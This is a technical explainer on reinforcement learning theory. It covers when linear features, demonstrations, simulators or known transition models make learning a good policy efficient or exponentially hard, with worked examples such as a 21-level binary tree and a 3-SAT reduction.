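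Points on a unit circle show how this is possible. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, because no point lies on the straight line between its neighbours. With eight evenly spaced points, the line can stay at least about 0.15 away from every point. With a million, that distance shrinks to about a hundred-billionth. More dimensions provide more room, since the number of unit vectors that can be placed at least a fixed distance apart grows exponentially with the dimension.

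The margin follows from the distance between the vectors. If two unit vectors p and q are at least t apart, then

p·q = 1 - |p - q|²/2 ≤ 1 - t²/2,

while p·p = 1. The plane of points x with p·x = 1 - t²/4 therefore has p on one side and all the other vectors on the other side, each at a distance of at least t²/4.

Each state gets one of these vectors, plus an extra entry of 1 that lets the plane miss the origin. As in the construction for values, the two actions use separate halves of the feature list. On a level with an exceptional state, the weights for a2 describe the plane that separates that state from the others. Action a2 then scores above 0 in the exceptional state and below 0 in the others, while a1 always scores 0. On a level without an exceptional state, the weights use only the extra entries and give a1 the higher score in every state.

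For any margin below a fixed constant, Theorem 4.3 gives a family of such problems with d features and an optimality gap of 1/(2 min{H, d}). Finding a 1/4-optimal policy with probability 0.9 takes at least on the order of

min{2^H, 2^d}

trajectories. The second term is there because Du and colleagues use a shorter tree when there are fewer features than levels. An ordinary reward at a leaf still rules out only that leaf, so with 21 levels the search again takes 943,718 trials.

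The corresponding supervised problem is easy. For the 21-level tree, 232 features are enough for a margin of Δ = 0.1. The perceptron, an early algorithm for learning linear classifiers, then makes at most 2/Δ² = 200 mistakes per level, by Albert Novikoff's 1962 result, and at most 4,000 over all twenty levels of choices, regardless of the number of states. But the perceptron's update after each mistake requires the right action, and a low reward at a leaf shows only that at least one of the twenty choices was wrong.

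### What a demonstration supplies

An expert can provide the missing labels. In the tree, one demonstration of the best path gives the right action in each of the twenty states along it, which is twenty bits, exactly enough to pick one path out of 1,048,576. The learner's first trial provides about 0.00002 bits on average, because it almost always ends with the reward the learner expected. A pretrained model that already favours good actions could provide the same kind of information as the expert.

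If episodes can start in many states, one demonstration is not enough, and the form of the policy begins to matter. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each state in the demonstrations as an example and the expert's action there as its label, which gives one supervised learning problem per level. Du and colleagues point out that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough for this method if the expert's policy is linear in the features.

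The demonstrations also solve the distribution mismatch, because they come from the states that a good policy visits. But they don't cover other states, so a learner that makes a mistake early on may reach a state the expert never visited, where it has no label to follow.

In these results, learning a linear policy is polynomial when there is only one choice to make, or when there are many choices and an expert shows the right actions. It is exponential when the learner has many choices to make and only the reward to learn from.

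The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* examines how far an expert's help depends on the learner's own policies. Its expert reports the value of any action the learner asks about. If the expert's policy is one of the N policies in the learner's class, an algorithm called AggreVaTe needs on the order of

H² ln(N/p) / epsilon²

episodes to do nearly as well as the expert with probability 1 - p, and A times as many questions. For twenty choices, the million one-feature policies, epsilon = 1/2 and p = 0.1, this comes to about 26,000 episodes, ignoring constants. This guarantee covers random transitions as well. In the tree itself, as Sun and colleagues showed, twenty episodes with such an expert are enough.

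If the expert's policy is outside the class, its advice can be worthless. The thesis sketches a problem in which one hidden path leads to a reward of 1 and every other path leads to a random final state. Each of the roughly 2^H final states has its own correct action, which also gives a reward of 1. The expert knows all the correct final actions, so it can get the full reward from almost anywhere and rates both actions at 1 in all the early states. These ratings are accurate, but they don't help the learner find the hidden path. The learner must either search for the path or learn a huge list of final actions that none of its policies can represent. If the class contains N policies, one for each possible hidden path, the learner needs on the order of N trials or questions, even though one policy in the class gets as much reward as the expert.

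### Which policy classes can be learned from reward alone?

Jia and colleagues asked which policy classes a learner can search efficiently in agnostic learning, where it assumes nothing about values and does not even assume that the class contains the best policy. The answer depends on the spanning capacity C, the largest number of state-action pairs that the class can reach at any one step of any deterministic MDP. C never exceeds the number of policies, the number of action sequences or the number of state-action pairs.

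The following classes for the 21-level tree show how little the number of policies matters.

| Policies in the class | Number of policies | Spanning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| the same action in all states of a level | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| a2 in exactly one state, a1 elsewhere | 1,048,575 | 21 |
| a2 in at most two states | about 550 billion | 211 |
| a2 in at most three states | about 190 quadrillion | 1,351 |
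| every deterministic policy | 2^1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |

The first row is the one-feature class, which has the largest spanning capacity possible for a class of its size. In the third row, every path contains at most two a2s, so there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 paths. A learner that knows the transitions can test them all in 211 trials and then calculate the value of all 550 billion policies. Allowing a2 in at most k states gives a spanning capacity of order H^k.

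Knowing something about the best policy therefore helps if it limits which states the policy can reach. Knowing that the policy is linear does not provide such a limit, because linear policies have an exponentially large spanning capacity in general, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note in their 2025 work on environment access.

Jia and colleagues prove that, for any policy class, the spanning capacity determines the number of samples a learner with a generative model needs in the worst case, up to a factor of about H ln N. For the upper bound, the learner draws one random next state and one reward for every state-action pair that policies in the class could reach. The result is a fixed tree in which the learner can follow every policy without further queries. It builds on the order of ln(N)/epsilon² such trees and averages each policy's results. The learner can test all N policies on each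 tree, just as it can test every hypothesis on one labelled example in supervised learning, but building a tree takes up to HC queries.

Similar bounds hold for ordinary interaction when the transitions are deterministic, but ordinary interaction can be much harder when they are random. The earlier problem with about a trillion combination locks comes from the proof of this. For any k between 2 and H, Jia and colleagues construct a class whose spanning capacity C is at most of order H^(4k+2), but which takes on the order of 1/epsilon^k trajectories to learn, up to a limit of 2^(H/3). If k is about √H and epsilon is 2^(-√H), the number of trajectories is exponential in H, which is far more than any polynomial in C and 1/epsilon.

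Ordinary interaction becomes efficient again if the policy class also has the sunflower property. This property requires a small core of policies that together can produce every trajectory of the other policies, except possibly those that pass through a few special states, which may differ for each policy. For policies that take a2 in exactly one state, the core can consist of the policy that always takes a1 and the twenty policies that take a2 on one whole level. The learner can then collect data about the entire class by running the core policies, and it separately studies any special states that it can reach often enough to matter. With this property, the number of trajectories needed is polynomial in the spanning capacity, the size of the core, the number of special states per policy, H, 1/epsilon and ln N. Jia and colleagues also show that neither the sunflower property nor a small spanning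 capacity is enough alone.

### Easier environments and better starting points

The spanning capacity is a worst case over all MDPs, and the MDP that the learner faces may be much simpler. The coverability of an MDP measures how well one fixed distribution over states and actions can cover the states and actions that policies in the class visit, with smaller values meaning better coverage. Jia and colleagues show that the spanning capacity is the largest coverability any MDP can have with the given class, but leave open whether the number of samples could depend on the coverability of the actual MDP instead.

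Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that knowing the form of the best policy is not enough in general, even with a generative model. In their family of MDPs, the coverability is only 2. The policy class is also closed under improvement, meaning that for any policy in the class and any step, the class contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, assuming the first policy is followed afterwards. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class still needs exponentially many queries.

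Their construction is a combination lock whose hidden states each have many possible appearances, 2^H for good states and 2^(2H) for bad ones, so a learner that queries the simulator on a random appearance will almost always get a bad state. The difficulty depends on the learner not knowing the transitions, which would reveal nearly all of the combination. In a deterministic MDP with a fixed start, coverability is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policy class can reach at any one step. If that number is small, a learner that knows the transitions can test every pair.

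Better starting states are not always enough either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues let the learner start episodes from a distribution that covers the states each policy visits to within a factor of 6. The learner may still need exponentially many samples if the policy class doesn't contain the best policy, because some starting states can't be reached in an ordinary episode, and their rewards obscure the information from the reachable states. When many different observations come from a few hidden states, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the learner can also return to states it has already seen and the starting distribution meets a somewhat stronger coverage condition.

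It is an open question what happens when the policy class contains the best policy and the learner has only a good starting distribution. A standard algorithm for this setting, policy search by dynamic programming, learns the last step first and works backwards. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* shows that this algorithm's errors can multiply from step to step until the loss is exponential in H, but no one has shown that every algorithm must have this problem.

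## When is a known deterministic model enough?

A known deterministic model is enough if the learner also has a moderate number of features that predict Q* exactly. In that case, the learner does not even need the model. Wen and Van Roy proved this for deterministic transitions and rewards, using an algorithm that starts out knowing neither.

### Optimistic constraint propagation

The algorithm is called optimistic constraint propagation. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions that includes Q*. With linear features, the set contains one function for every possible choice of weights. Wen and Van Roy, in *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*, give the full procedure, which repeats three steps:

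1. In each state, find the highest value that any remaining candidate gives to each action, and take the action for which this number is largest.
2. After the episode, work out a range for the value of each action taken. The value of the last action is simply its reward. The value of an earlier action is its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. If the remaining candidates disagree about that second part, the range runs from their lowest figure to their highest.
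3. Discard every candidate that gives one of these actions a value outside its range.

If action a in state s gave reward r and led to s', the new constraint is

r + min over Q of max over a' of Q(s', a') ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ r + max over Q of max over a' of Q(s', a'),

where Q runs over the candidates that remained at the start of the episode.

For a small linear example, take the four-leaf tree with different rewards and two features for each last step.

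| Last step | Leaf | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 in s1 | s3 | (1, 0) | 0.3 |
| a2 in s1 | s4 | (0, 1) | 0.4 |
| a1 in s2 | s5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 |
| a2 in s2 | s6 | (0.8, -0.6) | 0 |

Each reward is 0.3 times the first feature plus 0.4 times the second. The learner knows that rewards are a weighted sum of the two features, but doesn't know the weights w1 and w2. In s0, each action has its own feature, so the learner has to find the two weights separately. At first any action could be worth any amount, and the learner breaks ties in favour of a1.

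| Episode | Actions | Total reward | What the learner can now conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a1 | 0.3 | w1 = 0.3 |
| 2 | a1, a2 | 0.4 | w2 = 0.4, and a1 in s0 is worth at least 0.3 |
| 3 | a1, a2 | 0.4 | a1 in s0 is worth 0.4 |
| 4 | a2, a1 | 0.5 | a2 in s0 is worth 0.5 |

After two episodes the learner knows both weights, and therefore the rewards at s5 and s6, which it has never visited. Episode 3 repeats episode 2 because information moves back only one level at a time. In episode 4 the learner tries a2, whose value still has no upper limit, and then goes straight to s5. Every later episode is optimal. A learner that assumed unknown values to be 0 would have settled for the 0.3 at s3 after its first episode. If the learner had known the transitions, it could have stopped after two episodes and calculated the rest by dynamic programming.

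### How many episodes can go wrong

The number of suboptimal episodes is at most the eluder dimension. A state-action pair depends on a set of other pairs if any two candidates that agree on the set also agree on that pair. In the example, the step to s5 depends on the steps to s3 and s4. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no pair depends on the ones before it. Here it is 4, two for each level.

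Wen and Van Roy show that if Q* is among the candidates, the learner gets the best possible total reward in all but at most that many episodes, even if the starting state changes between episodes. In the example, three episodes were suboptimal.

The proof relies on the learner never discarding Q*, which holds because every range contains the true value. Suppose an episode includes a step whose value did not depend on the values the learner already knew exactly, and consider the last such step. All the remaining candidates agree on the values of the actions taken after it. The learner chose those actions because no candidate gave any alternative a higher value, so they are optimal. The range for the undetermined step therefore shrinks to its exact value. If there is no undetermined step, every action in the episode was optimal. Each suboptimal episode thus adds one pair to a sequence in which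 no pair depends on earlier ones, and the eluder dimension limits the length of that sequence.

With d linear features, the eluder dimension is at most d per step, or 20d in total for the 21-level tree. For a finite list of N candidates, it is at most N - 1. In a control problem with four state variables, one control and a quadratic Q*, it is 15 per step. If every episode starts in the same state, the learner can run one more episode than the total eluder dimension and then keep repeating the best one, which must be optimal.

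A learner that knows the transitions can instead work backwards from the last level. At each level, it tests up to d reachable actions with linearly independent features, following each with the best actions already found for later levels. It then calculates all the other values from those results. This also takes up to d trials per level, so knowing the transitions hardly improves the guarantee when the features are exact and nothing is random.

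No algorithm can guarantee fewer suboptimal episodes than the eluder dimension. Wen and Van Roy prove this with a problem whose episodes start in K different states, each with one good and one bad first action. For any algorithm, the rewards can be chosen so that its first attempt in each of the K states is wrong.

They also tested their algorithm on a chain of 50 states. For each step, the learner had 20 features: Q* itself, a constant, and 18 random ones. It took about 900 episodes to learn how to reach the reward, so the upper bound of 1,000 is fairly accurate for this problem. Choosing actions at random would take 5.6 × 10^14 episodes on average. But the chain has only 100 state-action pairs, so a learner that ignored the features and recorded the outcome of each pair would have needed at most 100 episodes. Features like these would save episodes only in a problem with far more states.

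### Why this does not contradict the lower bound

The learner in the 21-level tree needs at least 943,718 episodes, which is consistent with 20d + 1 episodes being enough because d is large for this tree. Exact features need 2^(H-1) dimensions at the last choice, one for each leaf, because the identity matrix has full rank. Adding the smaller numbers of dimensions for the earlier choices gives an upper bound of 2,097,150 suboptimal episodes, which is above the lower bound.

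The learner could instead start with a list of the 1,048,576 possible Q* functions, one for each leaf that could hold the reward. The eluder dimension of this list is 1,048,575, because observing a zero at one leaf doesn't determine the value at any untested leaf until only one untested leaf remains.

Wen and Van Roy show that if only s of the weights are non-zero, the eluder dimension can be as low as 2s per step. Their result requires that, when we write the features as a table with one row per state-action pair, any 2s rows and 2s columns form an invertible matrix. With 1,000 features and two non-zero weights, the dimension is then four per step, whereas Dong and Yang's method, which tolerates an error of 0.1, needed on the order of 100 million queries. The tree does not meet the invertibility condition if we give each possible last step its own feature. Q* then has just one non-zero weight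 at that level, but most 2s-by-2s matrices taken from the table contain a row of zeros, so the learner still has to search.

A class of functions with few parameters can also have a huge eluder dimension. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Its eluder dimension is exponential. The eluder dimension can be too pessimistic, though, since a different algorithm does better on this class.

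In the tree, however, a neuron with a threshold is exponentially hard to learn. The 23,290 random features from the earlier construction predict Q* to within 0.1, giving 1 for the rewarded path and at most 0.1 for everything else. A neuron that subtracts 0.1 from this prediction, replaces negative results with 0 and divides by 0.9 predicts Q* exactly, whichever path has the reward. The learner still needs 943,718 trials, because the features and the rewards have not changed. Exact predictions therefore help only if the class of functions also has a small eluder dimension, as linear functions of a few features do.

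### How much error the learner can tolerate

Real features rarely predict Q* exactly. Wen and Van Roy allowed for errors only in state aggregation, where the learner divides the state-action pairs into groups and assumes that all pairs in a group have the same value. If this assumption is off by at most delta, the number of episodes in which their algorithm loses more than 2 · delta · H(H+1) is at most the total number of groups across all H steps. For 20 steps, this threshold is 840 · delta. In the tree, a group containing two last steps would have an error of at least 1/2 whenever one of them had the reward, so keeping the error below 1/2 again requires a separate group for each last step.

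Another experiment used aggregation on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance for up to an hour. With 2,886 groups, the paper's algorithm collected orders of magnitude more reward than least-squares value iteration, an older method that averaged less than 7.2 seconds of balancing per episode over 1,000 episodes. The paper's algorithm also did much better when small random disturbances were added, so that the problem was no longer deterministic. The paper leaves open what happens with errors in other classes of functions.

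Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, solved it for problems with an optimality gap. (Two of them, Simon Du and Ruosong Wang, had also worked on the 2019 lower bounds.) If the error delta is at most of the order of

rho / √(eluder dimension),

the learner can find the optimal policy with a number of trajectories proportional to the eluder dimension. It needs neither a simulator nor the transition model, and only Q* has to be close to the class, not the values of every policy. Because of the errors, they use a more tolerant version of the eluder dimension, in which two candidates count as agreeing if they are close enough. For d linear features it is about d, up to a logarithm.

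For linear functions with features and weights of length at most 1, their exact condition is

rho ≥ 4 · delta · ( √(2d · log₂(16/rho²)) + 1 ).

With 100 features and a gap of 1, the error can be at most about 0.0085, and the learner has to explore at most 800 actions. With a gap of 0.1, the error can be at most about 0.0005, and the learner may have to explore about 2,100 actions.

### Predict where possible, explore otherwise

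The algorithm keeps a collection of state-action pairs whose optimal values it has already found. In each state, it checks every action. If the collection contains enough pairs with similar features, it predicts the action's value by least squares. Otherwise, it takes the action and repeats the procedure from the next state to find that state's optimal value. It then adds the action's reward to get the action's exact optimal value, which it stores in the collection.

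When every action in a state has either a prediction or an exact value, the learner picks the action with the highest value. It then follows that action to the end of the episode and reports the total reward it receives, not the prediction. The collection therefore contains only exact values, and errors don't grow from level to level.

In the four-leaf example, the learner first takes a1 in s0 and tries both actions in s1, which gives it the values 0.3 and 0.4. It then takes a2 in s0 and reaches s2, where it can predict the values of both actions, so it follows a1 to s5 and never visits s6.

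To decide whether it can predict an action with features φ, the learner checks whether

φᵀC⁻¹φ ≤ 1,

where C is the sum of φφᵀ over the pairs in the collection, plus rho²/16 times the identity matrix. The learner therefore needs to know the gap, or at least a lower bound on it. Whenever an action fails the test and joins the collection, the determinant of C at least doubles. Since the features have length at most 1, this can happen at most 2d · log₂(16/rho²) times.

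The test also limits the prediction error. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the n values in the collection. For an action that passes the test, the squares of the weights add up to at most 1, so their absolute values add up to at most √n. Each value in the collection differs from the linear function by at most delta, so these differences shift the prediction by at most delta · √n, which is where the square root of the dimension comes from. Under the condition on rho, the total error is at most half the gap, which is small enough to identify the best action.

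For other classes of functions, the learner has to find the action on which the candidate functions that fit its data disagree most. Du, Lee and colleagues assume it can do this, although the computation may be hard. Under this assumption, the number of trajectories it needs doesn't depend on the number of actions.

The same method works with random rewards if the learner repeats each new step and averages the results. The number of trajectories is still polynomial in the eluder dimension and the horizon, but it grows as 1/rho², where rho is the gap. Even in a multi-armed bandit, the number of samples must grow this fast.

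### Above the threshold

Du, Lee and colleagues adapt the binary tree to show that larger errors can make the problem exponentially hard. For any depth C, a learner needs on the order of 2^C trajectories in some problems with a gap of 1 and an error of order C/√d. They use a tree with C levels and give each level its own block of features, so one set of weights covers all the levels. Any remaining steps in the episode do nothing.

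Suppose there are a million features and the gap is 1.

| Error, delta | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| up to 0.000088 | at most about 8 million are enough |
| 0.1 | about 483 million can be necessary |
| 0.2 | about 520 quadrillion can be necessary |

An error of 0.1 allows a tree with 30 levels, and an error of 0.2 allows one with 60. Du, Lee and colleagues call their condition tight up to logarithmic factors, and the two results have the same dependence on √d as d grows. But at this size, the constants and logarithms leave a wide gap between them. The lower bound reaches 8 million only when the error is about 0.08, roughly 900 times the largest error for which the algorithm has a guarantee.

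Lattimore and colleagues only require the learner to find a near-optimal policy rather than the exact best one, so their results don't need the gap that Du, Lee and colleagues require, though they have the same factor of √d.

### When the learner cannot return to a state

The recursive algorithm often has to return to a state to try another action. With a fixed start and deterministic transitions, it can do this by repeating the actions that led there. If episodes start in random states, it may never visit the same state twice.

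*Frozen Policy Iteration* handles random starting states and noisy rewards, but it still requires deterministic transitions and makes a stronger assumption, that the features predict the values of every policy, not just the best one. In each episode, the learner finds the last step at which it took an action whose value it could not yet predict well, and records only the total reward from that step onwards. It has already explored the later states well, so it freezes its policy there, which keeps the recorded total a valid measurement of that policy. Over T episodes, the regret is of order d · H³ · √T, ignoring logarithms.

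*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) studies deterministic transitions under another assumption, that one step of dynamic programming always turns a linear value function into another linear one. Adding a feature can break this property, even though features that can represent Q* exactly can still do so after another is added.

### A case where the model makes the difference

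When transitions are random, a learner may be unable to return to a state even if every episode starts from the same state. Access to a simulator or to the transition model can then make an exponential difference.

Du and colleagues give a polynomial method for a learner with a simulator when Q* is exactly linear in d features and there is a gap rho. At each level, the learner selects d state-action pairs that form a barycentric spanner, meaning that every other pair's features are a weighted sum of the features of these d pairs, with all weights between -1 and 1. Selecting them takes no trials because the learner already has the feature map.

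The learner then works backwards from the last level. It starts the simulator many times from each of the d pairs, follows the best actions it has already found for the later levels, and averages the total rewards. These averages estimate Q* for the d pairs, and weighted sums of them estimate Q* for all the others. Each weight is between -1 and 1, so the error for any pair is at most d times the largest error among the averages. If every average is within rho/(2d) of its true value, the learner can identify the best action in every state at that level and move on to the level before it.

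By Hoeffding's inequality, if total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and p is the permitted failure probability, it is enough to run the simulator

2d² ln(2dH/p) / rho²

times from each pair. For 10 features, 20 steps, a gap of 0.5 and p = 0.1, this is 6,636 runs for each of 200 pairs, or about 1.3 million in all, regardless of the number of states. The gap is important because it turns approximate values into exactly the right actions, so errors at one level don't affect the next. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári in which an exponentially small gap makes the problem exponentially hard even with a simulator.

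In 2021, Wang and colleagues showed that ordinary interaction is not enough, settling a question that was open in 2019. They constructed problems with exactly linear Q* and a constant gap in which an ordinary learner needs a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H, even if it only has to come within 0.05 of the best value with probability 0.1.

These problems have one state for each action, plus a terminal state. One hidden action is best almost everywhere. It gives a reward between 1/4 and 3/4 and always leads to the terminal state. Any other action gives a small negative reward and leads to its corresponding state with probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise to the terminal state. The features are nearly orthogonal vectors scaled by these probabilities, and the negative rewards are just large enough to make Q* exactly linear.

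An ordinary learner can identify the hidden action only by taking it or by reaching the last step, where the rewards of all the actions depend on which one is hidden. Suppose there are 100 steps and 1,048,576 actions, which requires 1,775 features. The chance of reaching the last step is less than one in a trillion. An episode tests at most four actions on average, so the learner needs about 131,000 episodes for an even chance of finding the hidden action.

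A learner with a simulator can start at the last step, where each reward is a known linear function of the hidden action's vector, so it can calculate that vector with at most 1,775 queries. A learner that knows the transitions can identify the hidden action without any trials, by looking up which action always leads to the terminal state. The transitions of the binary tree don't provide this kind of information.

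The construction requires exponentially many actions in d, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a similar lower bound holds with polynomially many. They found additional conditions under which ordinary interaction is enough. One is that a policy's shortfall from the optimum doesn't vary too much among the states it reaches at a given step. This condition always holds for deterministic policies when transitions are deterministic and the start is fixed, because the policy reaches only one state at each step.

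| What the features predict | Randomness | Gap | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, exactly linear | none | not needed | ordinary interaction | at most dH suboptimal episodes |
| Q*, with error up to order rho/√d | none | rho | ordinary interaction | about d trajectories, up to logarithms |
| Q*, with error up to order rho/√d | rewards | rho | ordinary interaction | polynomial, growing as 1/rho² |
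| Q*, with error well above rho/√d | none | 1 | known transitions | can be exponential |
| every policy's values, exactly linear | rewards and starting states | not needed | ordinary interaction | polynomial |
| Q*, exactly linear | transitions and rewards | rho | simulator | polynomial |
| Q*, exactly linear | transitions | constant | ordinary interaction | can be exponential with exponentially many actions |

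## What do noisy rewards add, in samples and in computation?

When Q* is exactly linear in d features and nothing is random, each value the learner observes gives an exact equation for the unknown weights, and d independent equations determine them. If rewards are noisy, these equations hold only on average. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, and errors can grow as the learner works back from the last level to the first.

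Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) bounded how fast errors can grow in least-squares value iteration (*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*). The learner samples well-chosen actions at the last level, fits a linear function to their average rewards, and uses the fitted values as targets for the level before. Under their bound, each level may multiply the error by 2 + √(2d), where d is the number of features. With 10 features and 20 levels, an error at the last level may grow about 17 quadrillion times, so the learner would need more than 10^34 samples to guarantee an error below 0.1 at the start. A constant optimality gap, meaning that the best action's value exceeds every other action's by at least a fixed amount, prevents this growth.

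Noise can also hide a reward completely. If an action always gives a reward of 0.000001, a single trial distinguishes it from an action that always gives 0. If it instead gives a reward of 1 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, its mean is the same, but there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 trials will all return 0.

### One good action among a million

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári used such rewards to prove that a learner with a simulator and an exactly linear Q* may still need on the order of

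min{ e^(order d), 2^H }

queries. In their problems, one hidden action is the best in every state. Taking it gives a fixed reward and ends the episode, apart from some remaining steps in which nothing happens. Repeating an earlier action ends the episode without a reward. Any other action leads to a new state, which records the actions taken so far. If the learner reaches the last step without finding the hidden action, it gets a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise.

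The features come from nearly orthogonal vectors, one for each action, and the weights are a scaled copy of the hidden action's vector. If no dot product between different vectors exceeds 1/5, the hidden action's advantage roughly halves with each step. It starts above 1/4, but after twenty steps it is so small that the other actions' chance of a reward is at most one in 3,145,728. The last-step rewards contain enough information to work out the weights, but the learner almost always sees zeros.

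With twenty steps, 1,048,576 actions and 2,774 features, the proof shows that a learner needs at least 73,728 queries on average to come within 0.07 of the best value. With thirty steps, about a billion actions and 4,160 features, it needs at least about 75 million. If the last-step rewards had no noise, 2,774 queries would be enough in the first case, because the learner could solve for the weights.

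The transitions are deterministic, but they depend on the hidden action and the learner has to query them. A learner that already knew the transition model could look up which action ends the episode from the starting state, and would need no trials. This lower bound therefore applies when the learner has a generative model, but not when the transitions are known.

Wang and colleagues later adapted this construction to get their lower bound for ordinary interaction.

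The proof depends on the huge number of actions, but that alone doesn't make the problem hard. When the features predict the values of every policy, the method of Lattimore and colleagues needs only polynomially many queries, however many actions there are.

### A few hundred actions

Splitting each choice among a million actions into twenty choices between two creates new states between the original ones, and the learner would need features that predict their values too. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves that no such method can avoid the problem in general, because the number of queries can be exponential in min{d^(1/4), √H} even if the number of actions is only about min{d^(1/4), √H}.

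Their proof starts from a game in which the learner tries to guess a hidden list of p numbers, each +1 or -1. In each round, the learner makes a guess by changing at least a quarter of the entries in its previous guess, one per step. If the guess differs from the hidden list in fewer than p/4 places, the episode ends and the learner has a good chance of a reward of 1. Otherwise another round starts, and the chance of an eventual reward is multiplied by at most 25/32. After K wrong guesses, that chance is at most (25/32)^(K+1).

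For Q* to be linear, the value of the best policy has to be a simple function of the hidden list. Two lists w and w* of this kind differ in

(p - w·w*)/2

places, which is a linear function of w*. Weisz and colleagues chose the rewards so that the best policy always corrects wrong entries as quickly as possible, and its value is a polynomial of degree 4 in the entries of w*. Such a polynomial is a weighted sum of products of up to four entries. If we treat these products as the unknown weights and their known coefficients as features, the value is exactly linear in about p⁴ features.

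Any single guess is close to at most a fraction e^(-p/8) of all possible lists, so blind guessing takes a number of attempts exponential in p. The constants make the bound weak for small p. With p = 100 and about 100 million features, the bound for the guessing game is only about 800 queries. With p = 300, 150 rounds and about 8 billion features, it is about 60 trillion queries.

### TensorPlan

With a fixed number of actions, the TensorPlan algorithm needs only polynomially many queries. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021) introduced TensorPlan for problems in which the features predict V*, the value of the best action in each state.

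TensorPlan tests candidate weights by checking whether their predictions are consistent. With deterministic transitions, at least one action a in each state s must satisfy

r(s, a) + V*(s') - V*(s) = 0,

where s' is the next state. The learner doesn't know which action this is, but the product of the left-hand sides over all actions must be 0. With A actions, this product is a linear function of products of up to A weights. A candidate that fails the test in some state therefore gives the learner a new linear equation, and there can be at most (d+1)^A independent ones.

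With 10 features, this limit is 121 for two actions, 1,331 for three and about 26 billion for ten. The learner always tries the candidate with the highest predicted value at the start. If the candidate passes every test, the learner gets approximately the predicted reward. With noise, each test requires many samples because the learner must estimate mean rewards.

Weisz and colleagues extended TensorPlan to problems with deterministic transitions, noisy rewards and a linear Q*. The number of queries is polynomial in (dH/epsilon)^A.

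| Result | Number of actions | Queries | Transitions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden action | exponential in min{d, H} | exponential in min{d, H} | deterministic, but the learner has to query them | rewards at the last step |
| hidden list | about min{d^(1/4), √H} | exponential in min{d^(1/4), √H} | deterministic, but the learner has to query them | the reward that ends the episode |
| TensorPlan, linear Q* | fixed | polynomial | deterministic, but the learner has to query them | any rewards |

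The second lower bound also holds when V* and Q* are linear in every reachable state. If they are linear in every state, including unreachable ones, and the learner has all the features in advance, a different algorithm, from 2021, needs only polynomially many samples for any number of actions. Weisz and colleagues point out that this difference disappears if the learner has a list of the reachable states, since it can then ignore the rest.

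A known transition model provides this list. Knowing the model did not reduce the number of trials in the 21-level tree, but here it can reduce the number of queries from exponential to polynomial.

### A reward function in the form of a program

A learner that has the reward function as a computer program needs no samples, because it can run the program on any leaf. But it still has to find a leaf with a reward.

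The twenty choices in the 21-level tree can stand for twenty Boolean variables, with a1 setting the next variable to true and a2 setting it to false. Each leaf is then one assignment. If the program gives a reward of 1 when the assignment makes a logical formula true, finding a rewarded leaf means solving Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. If an algorithm could always find the best path in time polynomial in the number of levels and the length of the program, P would equal NP.

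With 20 variables, a computer can check all 1,048,576 assignments. With 200, there are about 10^60, too many to check, but the learner can still study the formula. Satisfiability solvers often use a formula's structure to rule out huge numbers of assignments at once, which a learner that only sees a zero at each leaf it tries cannot do.

The features in this example need not be useful. Kane and colleagues showed in 2022 that the computation does not become easy when V* and Q* are exactly linear in a moderate number of features, even with deterministic transitions and two actions.

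### Searching for a satisfying assignment

Their proof uses 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each, some of them possibly negated. An assignment is a solution if it gives at least one variable in every clause the required value. They assume that the formula has at most one solution. In 1985, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that this assumption doesn't make the problem easy.

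Each state of the MDP represents an assignment, and the starting state sets all v variables to false. The three actions in a state each flip one variable in the first clause that the assignment fails to satisfy. For example, the starting assignment fails the clause "x1 or x2 or x3", so the actions flip x1, x2 or x3. The solution satisfies every clause, so it gives at least one of the three variables a different value. At least one action therefore brings the learner a step closer to the solution, and a learner that always knew which one would finish in at most v steps.

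Rewards appear only at the solution or at the last step, H. After l steps, with an assignment that differs from the solution in k variables, the learner gets a reward of 1 with probability

(1 - (l + k)/(H + v))^r,

and 0 otherwise. The exponent r is a whole number chosen in advance. Each correct flip increases l by 1 and decreases k by 1, so l + k stays the same under the best policy. The formula therefore gives V* in every state. It is a polynomial of degree r in the hidden solution, so V* is exactly linear in at most about 2v^r features, by the same trick as in the guessing game. Q* is also linear, because rewards come only at the end.

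Kane and colleagues set H = v^r, which makes the reward at the last step extremely rare.

| Exponent r | Steps, H | Features, at most | Chance of a reward at the last step without the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | at most 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 2 million | at most 1 in a trillion |
| 4 | 100 million | 200 million | at most 1 in 10^24 |

Reaching the solution by the shortest route gives a reward with probability at least 0.98 in all three cases. Each increase of r by 1 multiplies the number of features by 100, but the first increase makes the last-step reward 100 million times rarer, and the second makes it a further trillion times rarer. For any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of d, we can choose r large enough that the algorithm will almost certainly receive only zeros before it finds the solution.

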